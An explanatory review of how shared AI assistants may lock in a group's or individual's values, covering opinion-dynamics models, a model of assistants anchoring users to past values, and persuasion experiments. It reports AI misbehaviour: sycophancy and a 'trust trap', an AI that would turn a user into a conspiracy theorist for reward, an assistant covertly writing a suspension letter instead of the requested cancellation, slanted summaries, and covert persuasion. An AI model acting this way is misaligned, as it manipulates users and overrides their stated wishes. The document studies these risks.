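# How Shared AI Assistants Change a Group's Values, and How Collective Lock-in Differs from Individual Lock-in

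## What value lock-in means and how group opinion is modelled

Value lock-in is a state in which values persist and resist change even when the reasons or conditions behind them have changed. The idea comes from philosophers who study the very long-term future. More recently, AI researchers have applied it to AI assistants that millions of people consult about the same questions. They worry that many small nudges could leave a whole group stuck in a set of values without anyone having planned it.

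Suppose a town of five thousand people disagrees about who should care for its elderly. One side thinks grown children owe their parents care at home. The other thinks the duty falls on the whole town, which should pay for a care home. Nearly everyone asks the same assistant, which slightly favours one side. This may hardly matter in a single conversation, but the residents then pass on to each other a bit of what the assistant told them. Later, its developer retrains it on what people write, which by now includes the residents' changed opinions. After a year, the town agrees much more than it did. It may have found good reasons to agree, or it may be stuck. One way to tell is to ask whether the town's view of what children owe their parents would change if conditions did, for example if half the young people moved away for work.

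### Values, beliefs and conventions

A value is a lasting view of what is good, right or important, such as the view that children owe their parents care. A belief is a view about a question of fact, such as whether old people stay healthier at home. A convention is a shared practice that works because everybody follows it, such as visiting a care home on Sundays. Saturdays would work just as well if everyone came then.

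The town could come to agree on all of these, but agreement would mean something different for each. The purpose of a convention is agreement. Agreement on a belief is good if the belief is true and bad if it is false, and evidence can in principle show which it is. There may be no such test for a value, or at least people disagree about whether there is one.

Much of the research on lock-in is about beliefs or conventions rather than values. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, discuss values and beliefs together. Their examples include geocentrism, which can be factually wrong, and slavery and racism, where they think there is no objective truth. But in their mathematical model, people estimate a quantity that has a true value, so it is strictly a model of belief. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, do model values,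 but they score them by how well they fit present conditions and treat norms as solutions to coordination problems, which makes these values fairly close to conventions. They say that they are not making an ethical claim by this, and that resisting one's society can be morally necessary.

So a result about beliefs needs an extra argument before it applies to values. Values might be easier to lock in, because there is no measurement to correct them, but they might also be harder to shift in the first place, since people often care more about them than about an estimate.

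### What "lock-in" refers to

Most uses of the term "value lock-in" go back to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, though the term is a little older. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, had already looked at whether a very capable AI with stable goals could fix its values in place permanently. According to the summary of MacAskill's book in Formation Research's *What is lock-in*, lock-in happens when a value system takes control of part or all of the world and then lasts for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes his phrase for this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity", and counts it among the book's contentious claims.

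In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents anyone from deviating. In the other, nobody takes over, and long competition between cultures leaves the "fittest" values as the most common. Hanson also doubted that immortality would be enough to keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations outlive their members and still change their values. The town fits neither process very well. Nobody has taken it over, and it isn't losing out in competition with other towns. If its values get stuck, it will be because its people and its assistant influence each other.

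Researchers now use the term in at least three senses, and it is easy to slide between them.

The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Qiu and colleagues similarly define lock-in formally as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. MacAskill has since grown uneasy with such definitions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that a society should also count as locked in if the people in charge could change it but never do. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. The definition sets no exact threshold for either level of uncertainty, so lock-in becomes a matter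 of degree. MacAskill now treats the broader idea of persistent path-dependence (lasting effects of events that could easily have gone otherwise) as central.

Tomašev and colleagues simulate a sudden change in conditions and count how many steps a population's modelled average well-being takes to regain 90% of its earlier level. They present this slow recovery as a model of MacAskill's concept of value lock-in. That seems like a stretch when the population does recover, since a temporary delay is quite different from permanent lock-in. But delays can do plenty of damage, and unlike permanence, they can be measured.

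**Loss of diversity.** Here lock-in means one position becomes dominant and the alternatives fade or vanish. Qiu and colleagues use falling diversity as a sign of lock-in because nobody can observe permanence directly.

These can come apart. The town might reach complete agreement and then change its mind together the following year, in which case it has lost diversity without being stuck. Or it might stay split down the middle for thirty years with nobody moving an inch, which is about as stuck as a town can be with its diversity intact. Evidence for lock-in in one sense is therefore only partial evidence for it in another. (There is also a separate use of the phrase: Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, mean by "AI lock-in" that people come to depend on AI services and lose their own skills, which is a different matter.)

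Individual lock-in means that one person's values stay the same and resist change. In collective lock-in, this happens to the distribution of values in a group, or to a norm the group shares, whether or not each member's own values are locked in.

### DeGroot: repeated averaging

To say anything precise about the town, we need a model of how people's opinions affect each other. Nearly all the work on AI and group values builds on a few old models from the study of social networks. These models represent each opinion as a number and divide time into rounds.

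The simplest carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

xᵢ(n+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(n)

Here xᵢ(n) is person i's opinion in round n, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, with each person's weights adding up to 1. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), the psychologist John French had earlier proposed a special case to measure social power. DeGroot's version was a procedure for experts who wanted to merge their probability estimates, so it also began as a model of belief. Averaging makes sense for experts who each hold some of the evidence, but it is less clear why anyone should use it to decide what children owe their parents, although people may well do something like it in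 practice.

Three residents, Ana, Ben and Carla, place their opinions on a scale from 0 (the town should provide all the care) to 10 (the children should). Ana starts at 1, Ben at 2 and Carla at 10. Ben talks to both women, but Ana and Carla never talk to each other. With the weights from an example in Proskurnikov and Tempo, Ana and Carla each give half their attention to their own opinion and half to Ben's, while Ben gives a third to each of the three opinions. After one round Ana is at (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, Ben at (1 + 2 + 10)/3 = 4.33, and Carla at (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The gap between Ana and Carla halves every round, and all three converge on 4.

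The final opinion of 4 is a bit below the plain average of their starting points, 4.33, because Ben sits in the middle of the network. His starting view has a weight of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each, so the final opinion is (2×1 + 3×2 + 2×10)/7 = 4. These weights are what French meant by social power.

Consensus is hard to avoid in this model. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) states that a group reaches consensus if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting opinion has reached everybody. As long as everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, whether the group agrees depends only on who listens to whom. The size of the weights affects how long agreement takes and which opinion the group settles on.

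Now suppose there is also an assistant that always answers 7, and only Ben consults it, giving it 1% of his attention. Ana, Ben and Carla all eventually end up at 7, because the assistant's answer is the only one that never changes. They take roughly 160 rounds to get halfway there. If people behaved this way, any source that never changed its answer and had any influence at all would eventually bring every connected town to that answer, as long as the town had no other holdouts.

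Decades ago, the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that many models of group opinion ended in universal agreement, which real groups don't seem to reach. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions that real communities show.

### Friedkin-Johnsen: averaging with an anchor

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave one answer: people keep returning to where they started. In their model each person still averages, but mixes the result with a fixed share of their original opinion:

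xᵢ(n+1) = (1 − kᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(n) + kᵢ xᵢ(0)

The number kᵢ is person i's stubbornness. At kᵢ = 0 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at kᵢ = 1 the person never changes their opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that, unlike many models of opinion, this one has support from experiments with small and medium-sized groups. That evidence does not cover populations the size of a town or a country.

Ana, Ben and Carla have the same starting opinions and weights as before, and k = 0.5 for all of them. In the first round, Ana's average is still 1.5, but she mixes it equally with her original opinion of 1 and gets 1.25.

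| Round | DeGroot: Ana, Ben, Carla | Friedkin-Johnsen (k = 0.5): Ana, Ben, Carla |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 10 | 1, 2, 10 |
| 1 | 1.50, 4.33, 6.00 | 1.25, 3.17, 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.92, 3.94, 5.17 | 1.60, 3.07, 7.79 |
| 3 | 3.43, 4.01, 4.56 | 1.67, 3.08, 7.72 |
| In the end | 4, 4, 4 | 1.69, 3.08, 7.69 |

They move toward each other and then stop, with Ana and Carla still 6 points apart. A lower stubbornness of k = 0.2 leaves a gap of 3. In this network the final gap is 18k/(1 + k), so any stubbornness above zero leaves some permanent disagreement.

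The assistant also has far less influence in this model. If Ben again gives 1% of his attention to a machine that always answers 7, then at k = 0.5 nobody's final opinion moves by more than about 0.02 points. In DeGroot's model, the same assistant eventually pulled everyone's opinion to 7. Conclusions about shared assistants therefore depend in large part on how stubborn people are, which has to be measured.

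The two models also respond differently to a shock. Suppose the DeGroot trio has settled at 4, and then an experience knocks Carla down to 0.5. The others pull her back up, but she also pulls them down, and the group settles at 3 and stays there. The trio agreed completely, yet one shock changed its opinion permanently. If the same shock moves Carla in the Friedkin-Johnsen trio but leaves her anchor unchanged, all three drift back to exactly the differing opinions they held before. Only a change in the anchors, the stubbornness or the weights would move them permanently. If lock-in means resistance to change, the group that still disagrees is therefore more locked in than the group that reached consensus.

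Tomašev and colleagues point out that a personal assistant can act as an anchor of this kind, pulling its user toward its record of the user's past values. But this anchor moves, because the record is updated.

### Bounded confidence: ignoring people who are too different

A third family of models drops the assumption that people listen to the same others forever. In bounded-confidence models, people take in an opinion only if it lies within some distance c of their own. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, people meet in pairs and move closer if they are near enough to begin with. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause have everyone update at once, each averaging over all the people within reach:

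xᵢ(n+1) = the average of all xⱼ(n) for which |xⱼ(n) − xᵢ(n)| ≤ c

The distance can also vary from person to person. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) gives an example in which two people meet and one learns nothing because the other's opinion is outside the range of opinions he is open to.

If Ana, Ben and Carla follow this rule with c = 3 and talk to the same people as before, Ana and Ben are close enough to listen to each other and meet at 1.5. Ben and Carla no longer listen to each other, so Carla stays at 10. With c = 8, Ben and Carla are just close enough to listen to each other, so opinions change as in DeGroot's model and all three end at 4. Raising the tolerance from 7.9 to 8 therefore turns a permanent split into full agreement. DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's model are linear and never jump like this.

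Shocks also have different effects here. With c = 3, an event that moves Carla from 10 to 6 leaves her cut off, but one that moves her to 4 brings her close enough to Ben for the three of them to converge. The split survives small shocks but not large ones, so whether to call it irreversible depends on the size of the shock.

### Notation

Papers in this field use the same letters for different things. The meaning of λ varies most. In Proskurnikov and Tempo, λ is how open a person is to influence, the opposite of stubbornness. In Tomašev and colleagues, it is how fast an assistant updates its picture of the user, and in Qiu and colleagues, λ₁ and λ₂ are degrees of trust. The matrix A holds the weights people give each other in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), while Tomašev and colleagues use A for openness to influence when they write out the Friedkin-Johnsen model.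 The letters below keep the same meaning in every section.

| Letter | Meaning | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| a | AI influence: how strongly an assistant pulls its user toward the values it attributes to that user | α, "alignment strength", in Tomašev and colleagues |
| r | Update rate: how fast a personal assistant revises its model of the user | λ in Tomašev and colleagues |
| s | Social influence: how strongly people's connections pull on their values | w_soc in Tomašev and colleagues |
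| e | Learning from conditions: how strongly people adjust their values to what works in present circumstances | w_learn in Tomašev and colleagues |
| k | Stubbornness: the weight people keep on their original opinion | 1 − λ in Proskurnikov and Tempo |
| t_A, t_U | The trust the AI places in each user, and each user in the AI | λ₁ and λ₂ in Qiu and colleagues |

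## How a personal assistant can hold one user to past values

A personal assistant builds its picture of a user from what the user has already said and done, so the picture is always a little out of date. This hardly matters while the user stays the same, but when the user starts to change, advice based on the old picture can slow the change. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this, and for a single user it is simple enough to solve by hand.

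Carla, who thinks that children should care for their elderly parents, is at 10 on the town's scale. Then half the young people move away for work. Suppose the view that works best in the town is now at 4. On her own, Carla would gradually move towards 4 as she watched how her neighbours coped. But her assistant has years of conversations from when she was at 10, and it starts from those when she asks how to plan for her old age.

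### The two equations

Call Carla's view V, the assistant's picture of her view M, and the view that fits present conditions E. They are linked like this:

V changes at the rate a(M − V) + e(E − V)

M changes at the rate r(V − M)

The assistant (a) and experience (e) both influence Carla's values, while the assistant's picture of those values updates toward her current ones at rate r. The model assumes that people trust an assistant more when it reflects their values well, and that this trust gives it influence. Experiments on persuasion suggest that AI can shift people's views, but the value of a is a guess.

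### Falling behind when conditions drift

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. After a while Carla and the picture both move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The picture only moves at speed v if r(V − M) = v, so it trails Carla by v/r. Carla only moves at speed v if e(E − V) − a·v/r = v. Rearranging gives her lag:

E − V = v(a + r)/(r·e)

Put another way, Carla is (1 + a/r)/e steps behind the times. With the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues (r = 0.1, e = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step), that comes to:

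| AI influence a | Steps behind | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.24 |

How far Carla falls behind depends on the ratio of a to r. An assistant with a = 0.5 that updates at r = 0.5 leaves her 40 steps behind, the same as the much weaker assistant in the middle row.

Users also hand some tasks to the assistant in the model, and it carries them out according to its picture of the user, which lags even further behind than the user does. The total error is the sum of the user's squared error and the picture's, weighted by how often people use the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues prove that this total always rises with a, so any fixed level of influence above zero adds error.

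The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its equations give influence a harm but no benefit. Influence only pulls people toward their past, and the assistant does its delegated tasks equally faithfully whatever a is. In the simulations, where users also wander at random, weak influence combined with a lot of wandering left people worse off, so some steadying influence is apparently useful.

### Recovering from a shock

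Now let the best-fitting view jump from 10 to 4 and stay there. Write u for Carla's distance from 4 and m for the picture's distance from 4. Then u changes at the rate −(a + e)u + a·m, and m at the rate r(u − m). If both shrink in proportion to exp(xt), x has to satisfy (x + a + e)(x + r) = a·r, which multiplies out to

x² + (a + r + e)x + r·e = 0

Both solutions are negative, and the one nearer zero sets the pace. Its inverse is the slowest time constant, roughly the time in which the remaining gap falls to 37% of its size. It is about 20 steps for a = 0, 46 for a = 0.1 and 128 for a = 0.5. Here is where that leaves Carla:

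| Steps after the shock | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

At first the assistant makes no difference, because its picture of the user's values is still accurate. It starts to hold her back only once her values begin to change.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated shocks in a population of 1,000 users, each with an assistant. They moved the best-fitting values by 0.8 in a random direction and found that recovery took much longer as a rose. When they also varied r, recovery times rose steeply where a was above 0.25 and r was below 0.1, so a strong pull delayed recovery most when the assistant's picture of the user was out of date.

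A separate run applied an extreme shock of 1.5 at step 30 to populations with a = 0.1 and a = 0.5. The population with a = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the paper describes the one with a = 0.5 as trapped in a state of poor fit. But the run stopped at step 150, which is 120 steps after the shock and less than one time constant. If the run used the default r and e, the equations imply that about 37% of the a = 0.5 population's original gap from the new conditions remained at that point and was still shrinking. The gap would presumably have closed in a longer run.

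### Why the user may not notice

Users in the model rely on the assistant with probability exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between their values and the assistant's picture of them. Reliance therefore depends on how well the picture fits the user, not on whether either fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap", in which user and assistant can fall behind the world together while the user sees no reason to stop relying on the assistant.

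Under steady drift, the mismatch d between the user and the assistant's picture of them is v/r = 0.02 whatever the assistant's strength a, so people use the assistant 99.8% of the time whether it holds them 40 or 120 steps behind. After a shock of 1.5, use falls to about 72% at a = 0.1 but only to 94% at a = 0.5, because the stronger assistant keeps its user closer to its picture and leaves less mismatch to notice.

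Sycophancy makes this worse. Tomašev and colleagues add a sycophancy index between 0 and 1, written z here, and multiply the exponent by 1 − z. At z = 0.9, the dip is only to 97% instead of 72%.

They describe the trap as a feedback loop in which trust leads to use and use leads to influence. The equations don't contain that loop, because the pull a stays constant, and a user who gave up on the assistant would feel it just as strongly. The trap explains why a user might never think of leaving, but it doesn't add to the delays in the table.

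An assistant can also make Carla's values lag further behind conditions in the town by slanting the news she gets. Suppose she learns about the town partly by asking the assistant for summaries, and a share f of what she learns reflects its picture of her rather than real conditions. This has the same effect as raising a to a + f·e and cutting e to (1 − f)e. With the default settings, her lag grows from 40 steps to 90 at f = 0.5, and to 490 at f = 0.9. Even with a = 0, it grows from 20 steps to 50 at f = 0.5, so an assistant that never nudges anyone could still increase their lag if it slants its reports. If its reports are accurate, f is zero, even for someone who gets all their news from it.

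### Delay or capture?

Once conditions stop changing, the equations settle for any positive a, r and e. The assistant's picture of Carla comes to match her values, so M − V becomes zero and the assistant's pull disappears. She ends up at 4 however strong the assistant was. If conditions keep drifting, the lag persists but doesn't grow without limit. In this model, then, the assistant can delay the change in Carla's values, possibly for a long time, but can't hold her to her past values permanently.

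That conclusion depends heavily on e being above zero. Suppose nothing in the town has changed, and Carla moved from 10 to 4 because of a long talk with her mother. Outside conditions favour neither view, so e = 0. Carla and the picture then settle permanently at (r·V + a·M)/(a + r), where V and M are their starting values. With a = r = 0.1, that is 7. Raising a to 0.5 makes it 9, so the assistant has undone most of her change of mind. The effect is also permanent if f reaches 1, because then she learns nothing directly from the world.

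Values may often be like this. Experience can show Carla that home care is no longer practical, but it is less obvious how experience would correct her view of what children owe their parents. But she presumably still remembers what her mother said, and the model has no term for reasons.

The model also assumes that present conditions deserve to be followed. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this can be wrong, for instance when a society is eroding human rights protections, and that an anchor in people's earlier values might then protect them. The same arithmetic shows how the assistant can help in such cases. If a moral panic lasts 20 steps, a user with no assistant moves 63% of the way towards it, compared with 44% at a = 0.1 and 20% at a = 0.5.

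### How quickly real assistants update

Nobody has measured r for a real assistant in these units, but researchers have tested whether assistants notice that a user has changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changed a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preference. The models then had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. One of the options reflected the outdated preference.

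All 25 models chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, though newer models have since overtaken it. For two of the newest models tested, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, while giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. So the models seem to struggle more with working out what an event means for the user than with finding it. The test is harder than ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

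They also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, and the results complicate the case for fast updating. People rated six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large shift, defined as a change of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six ratings. An assistant that assumed a big change after every event would usually be wrong. Most of the preferences concerned everyday things like food or work style, and deeper values may change more slowly.

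*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that on a different test of tracking changed preferences, the best system, GPT-5.5 with a text memory, still used the outdated stance 25.7% of the time. One technical fix, used in *TransMem* (2026), is to record each transition from an old preference to a new one so that the assistant can tell which is current. This gave the best overall scores on two memory benchmarks with both models tested.

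An assistant might also notice the change and resist it. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models each spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee, Alex. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. Yang retested five of the models without the earlier conversation, and all five wrote every letter. Yang calls this a "temporal counterpoint to sycophancy", since the assistant defers to the user's earlier self instead of the present one.

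Yang then tested what this does to people. In a fictional scenario, 360 participants backed a startup, changed their minds, and asked an assistant with pre-written replies for a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them, and 45 sent it. Afterwards, 70% of this group said they had wanted a suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant had complied. They rated their assistant as no pushier than the compliant one. This looks a lot like the trust trap, although the test used only one scenario, about money, and the participants had no real history with the assistant.

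### Loosening the anchor

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that backs off when its user is struggling to keep up. Its influence would fall in proportion to the user's squared distance from present conditions, and return to a normal level a₀ as the user caught up:

a changes at the rate −η·a(V − E)² + κ(a₀ − a)

Here η sets how sharply the assistant's influence drops and κ how quickly it returns. In their simulation, a fixed a of 0.8 kept the user near the old values after a shock, while the adaptive version let the user move away from them. But weakening the influence wasn't enough by itself, because the picture stayed near the old values and began to pull the user back once a recovered. They therefore make r rise with the same squared distance, so that the picture catches up with the user before a recovers.

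This rule is hard to use because of the term V − E, which requires an assistant to know which values fit present conditions and how far its user falls short of them. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need some stand-in for this, but they don't choose one. Complaints about life in general might work for practical matters, but they would be unlikely to show what Carla owes her mother.

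A further problem is that during a harmful change, such as a moral panic, this assistant would classify the user as lagging behind conditions and hold them less firmly to their past values, removing the protection just when it was useful. Keeping *a* low or *r* high all the time would avoid the need to know *E*, but it would also give up the steadying effect.

### Which version of the user should count?

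The assistant in this model has no aim of its own and holds people back only because its picture of their values is out of date. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that are trained to score well by a person's standards but can also change those standards. They represent the standards as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. In their framework, each action can alter both the world and the person's reward function, and the mathematics doesn't determine which version of that function to use.

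One example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted he rates every further step at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Scoring everything by Bob's original standards can produce what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If the AI learned Bob's standards when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will try to keep him one and pull him back if he recovers. They make a similar point about Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought and whose therapy chatbot learns to encourage them. Periodic retraining may not help, because a locked-in person may just repeat that they want to stay as they are. In the two equations, by contrast, faster updating always shortens the delay. Carla's experience keeps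 pulling her toward present conditions, while Bob may have no similar influence on him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Allows any influence the person ends up approving of |
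| Initial | The person at the start | Can cause lock-in, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person at this moment only | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
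| Privileged | One version picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often only inaction passes |

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the last of these will tend to recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often fine, so the task is to govern it. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The AI should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and leave them able to endorse what happened when they look back. It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast,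 compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline.

This last constraint would catch an assistant that holds people still as well as one that pushes them. Fifty steps after the shock, Carla would be at 4.5 with no influence from her assistant and at 7.8 with strong influence. The difference of 3.3 counts as influence even though the assistant only slowed her down. The constraint also makes up for a weakness in the test of looking back, which an AI could otherwise pass by changing the person who looks back. But nobody can observe what Carla would have thought without her assistant, so in practice one would have to compare groups of users. Kanwal and Tran add that the no-assistant path is a poor standard when that path is harmful, as in addiction. They grant that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

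Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers the same choice from the adviser's side. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" and stick to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever the user now claims to value. Dropping anchor ignores real growth, while chasing the horizon indulges weakness of will. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who tells the adviser they no longer care about giving up meat. The adviser may have misunderstood the user's values from the start, the user may have changed, or the user may be making excuses, and the last two can sound exactly the same.

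Lang would give the adviser two descriptions of the user, one of who they are now and one of who they hope to become, and have it advise them on closing the gap. The equations of Tomašev and colleagues include no pull toward the person the user hopes to become, and their assistant knows only the user's past. Both of Lang's descriptions can be revised through what Lang calls "co-reasoning", in which the adviser asks what changed and why, and the user can challenge the adviser's reasons. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause.

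Lang considers the objection that this could entrench awful values. Lang replies that an adviser could refuse the most repugnant ones and that bad values tend not to survive close questioning, though the second claim seems optimistic. Lang also concedes that people may defer to the adviser's account of who they are and come to fit it even if it was mistaken. For users without strong views on the matter, Lang suggests a default adviser that influences them only lightly.

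This proposal is in some tension with Yang's results. When Claude asked the executive to explain the change of mind before writing the letter, it was doing roughly what Lang recommends, and Yang counts that as lock-in. In the experiment with people, 88% sent the letter when the assistant complied, compared with 47% when it reopened the decision by citing the participant's own earlier reasons and 61% when it only asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Whether this influence is harmful or helpful depends on whether the change of mind was a good one, which the assistant can't easily tell.

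Lang's rule for unclear cases is that the adviser should leave its pictures unchanged until it learns more. In the equations, that means setting r to zero for any change the user can't explain. Lang also notes that values sometimes shift so gradually that people don't notice until something reveals the change. People are least able to explain these gradual changes, so an adviser following the rule would tend to hold them to their old values.

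## How far AI changes an individual's views

Experiments with real people show roughly how far an assistant can move someone's views, and sometimes how much of the change remains later. Most measure opinions about policies or judgements of particular acts, and very few measure values. The experiments can't be used directly to set a, the AI influence parameter in the personal-assistant model, because a step in the model has no fixed length in days or weeks.

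Researchers often report these shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers differ to begin with. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group past about 8% of the others.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the tool were about twice as likely to argue its side. In a survey at the end of the session, 45% of those with the favourable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.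 The favourable tool shifted views by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical tool shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Participants wrote 63% of the sentences in their posts without accepting any suggestion from the tool, and took only 11.5% whole from it. Few noticed the tool's slant. Even among people who disagreed with the tool, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete that favoured testing, and some read the AI's arguments as a list before they started. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the people who wrote alone. The list had a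 weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain all of the shift. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted no suggestions, but their views also shifted.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks beforehand, and found that individuals' views did shift. Neither warning people about the bias in advance nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

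Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Reactive Writers*. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants, asked them what they had been thinking, and then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had decided what to say. The writer then judged the suggestion instead of searching their own memory, and elaborated on whatever it had raised. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished essays even after the analysis accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

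All of these experiments shifted opinions about policies or the effects of a technology. An opinion on the death penalty may be closely tied to a person's values, but one of the AI's suggestions was that executions violate the US constitution, and someone could accept that without caring any more or less about punishment or mercy. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, and they used tools built to take sides, so an ordinary autocomplete with a milder slant would probably shift opinions less.

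### Persuasive conversation

Tomašev and colleagues cite two studies of AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These conversations changed beliefs about facts, and the change was an improvement if the theories were false. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. That figure compares GPT-4 with human persuaders but doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

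Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations. In the tests on policy opinions, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Chatting with the AI systems moved their ratings about 14 points more than chatting about a neutral topic did, while chatting with the elite debaters moved them 8.3 points more.

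The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could barely tell which claims were accurate. So an AI that can talk people out of conspiracy theories could presumably use the same method to promote them.

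Most of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people re-rate their opinions five to ten months later (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment on UK political opinions, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. At that rate, less than a thousandth would have remained after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the fading slows and leaves a small effect. In the terms of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people return most of the way to their anchor, and the anchor itself may have moved a little.

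People may change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The amount people felt they had learned predicted how much their attitudes changed, but not whether they acted.

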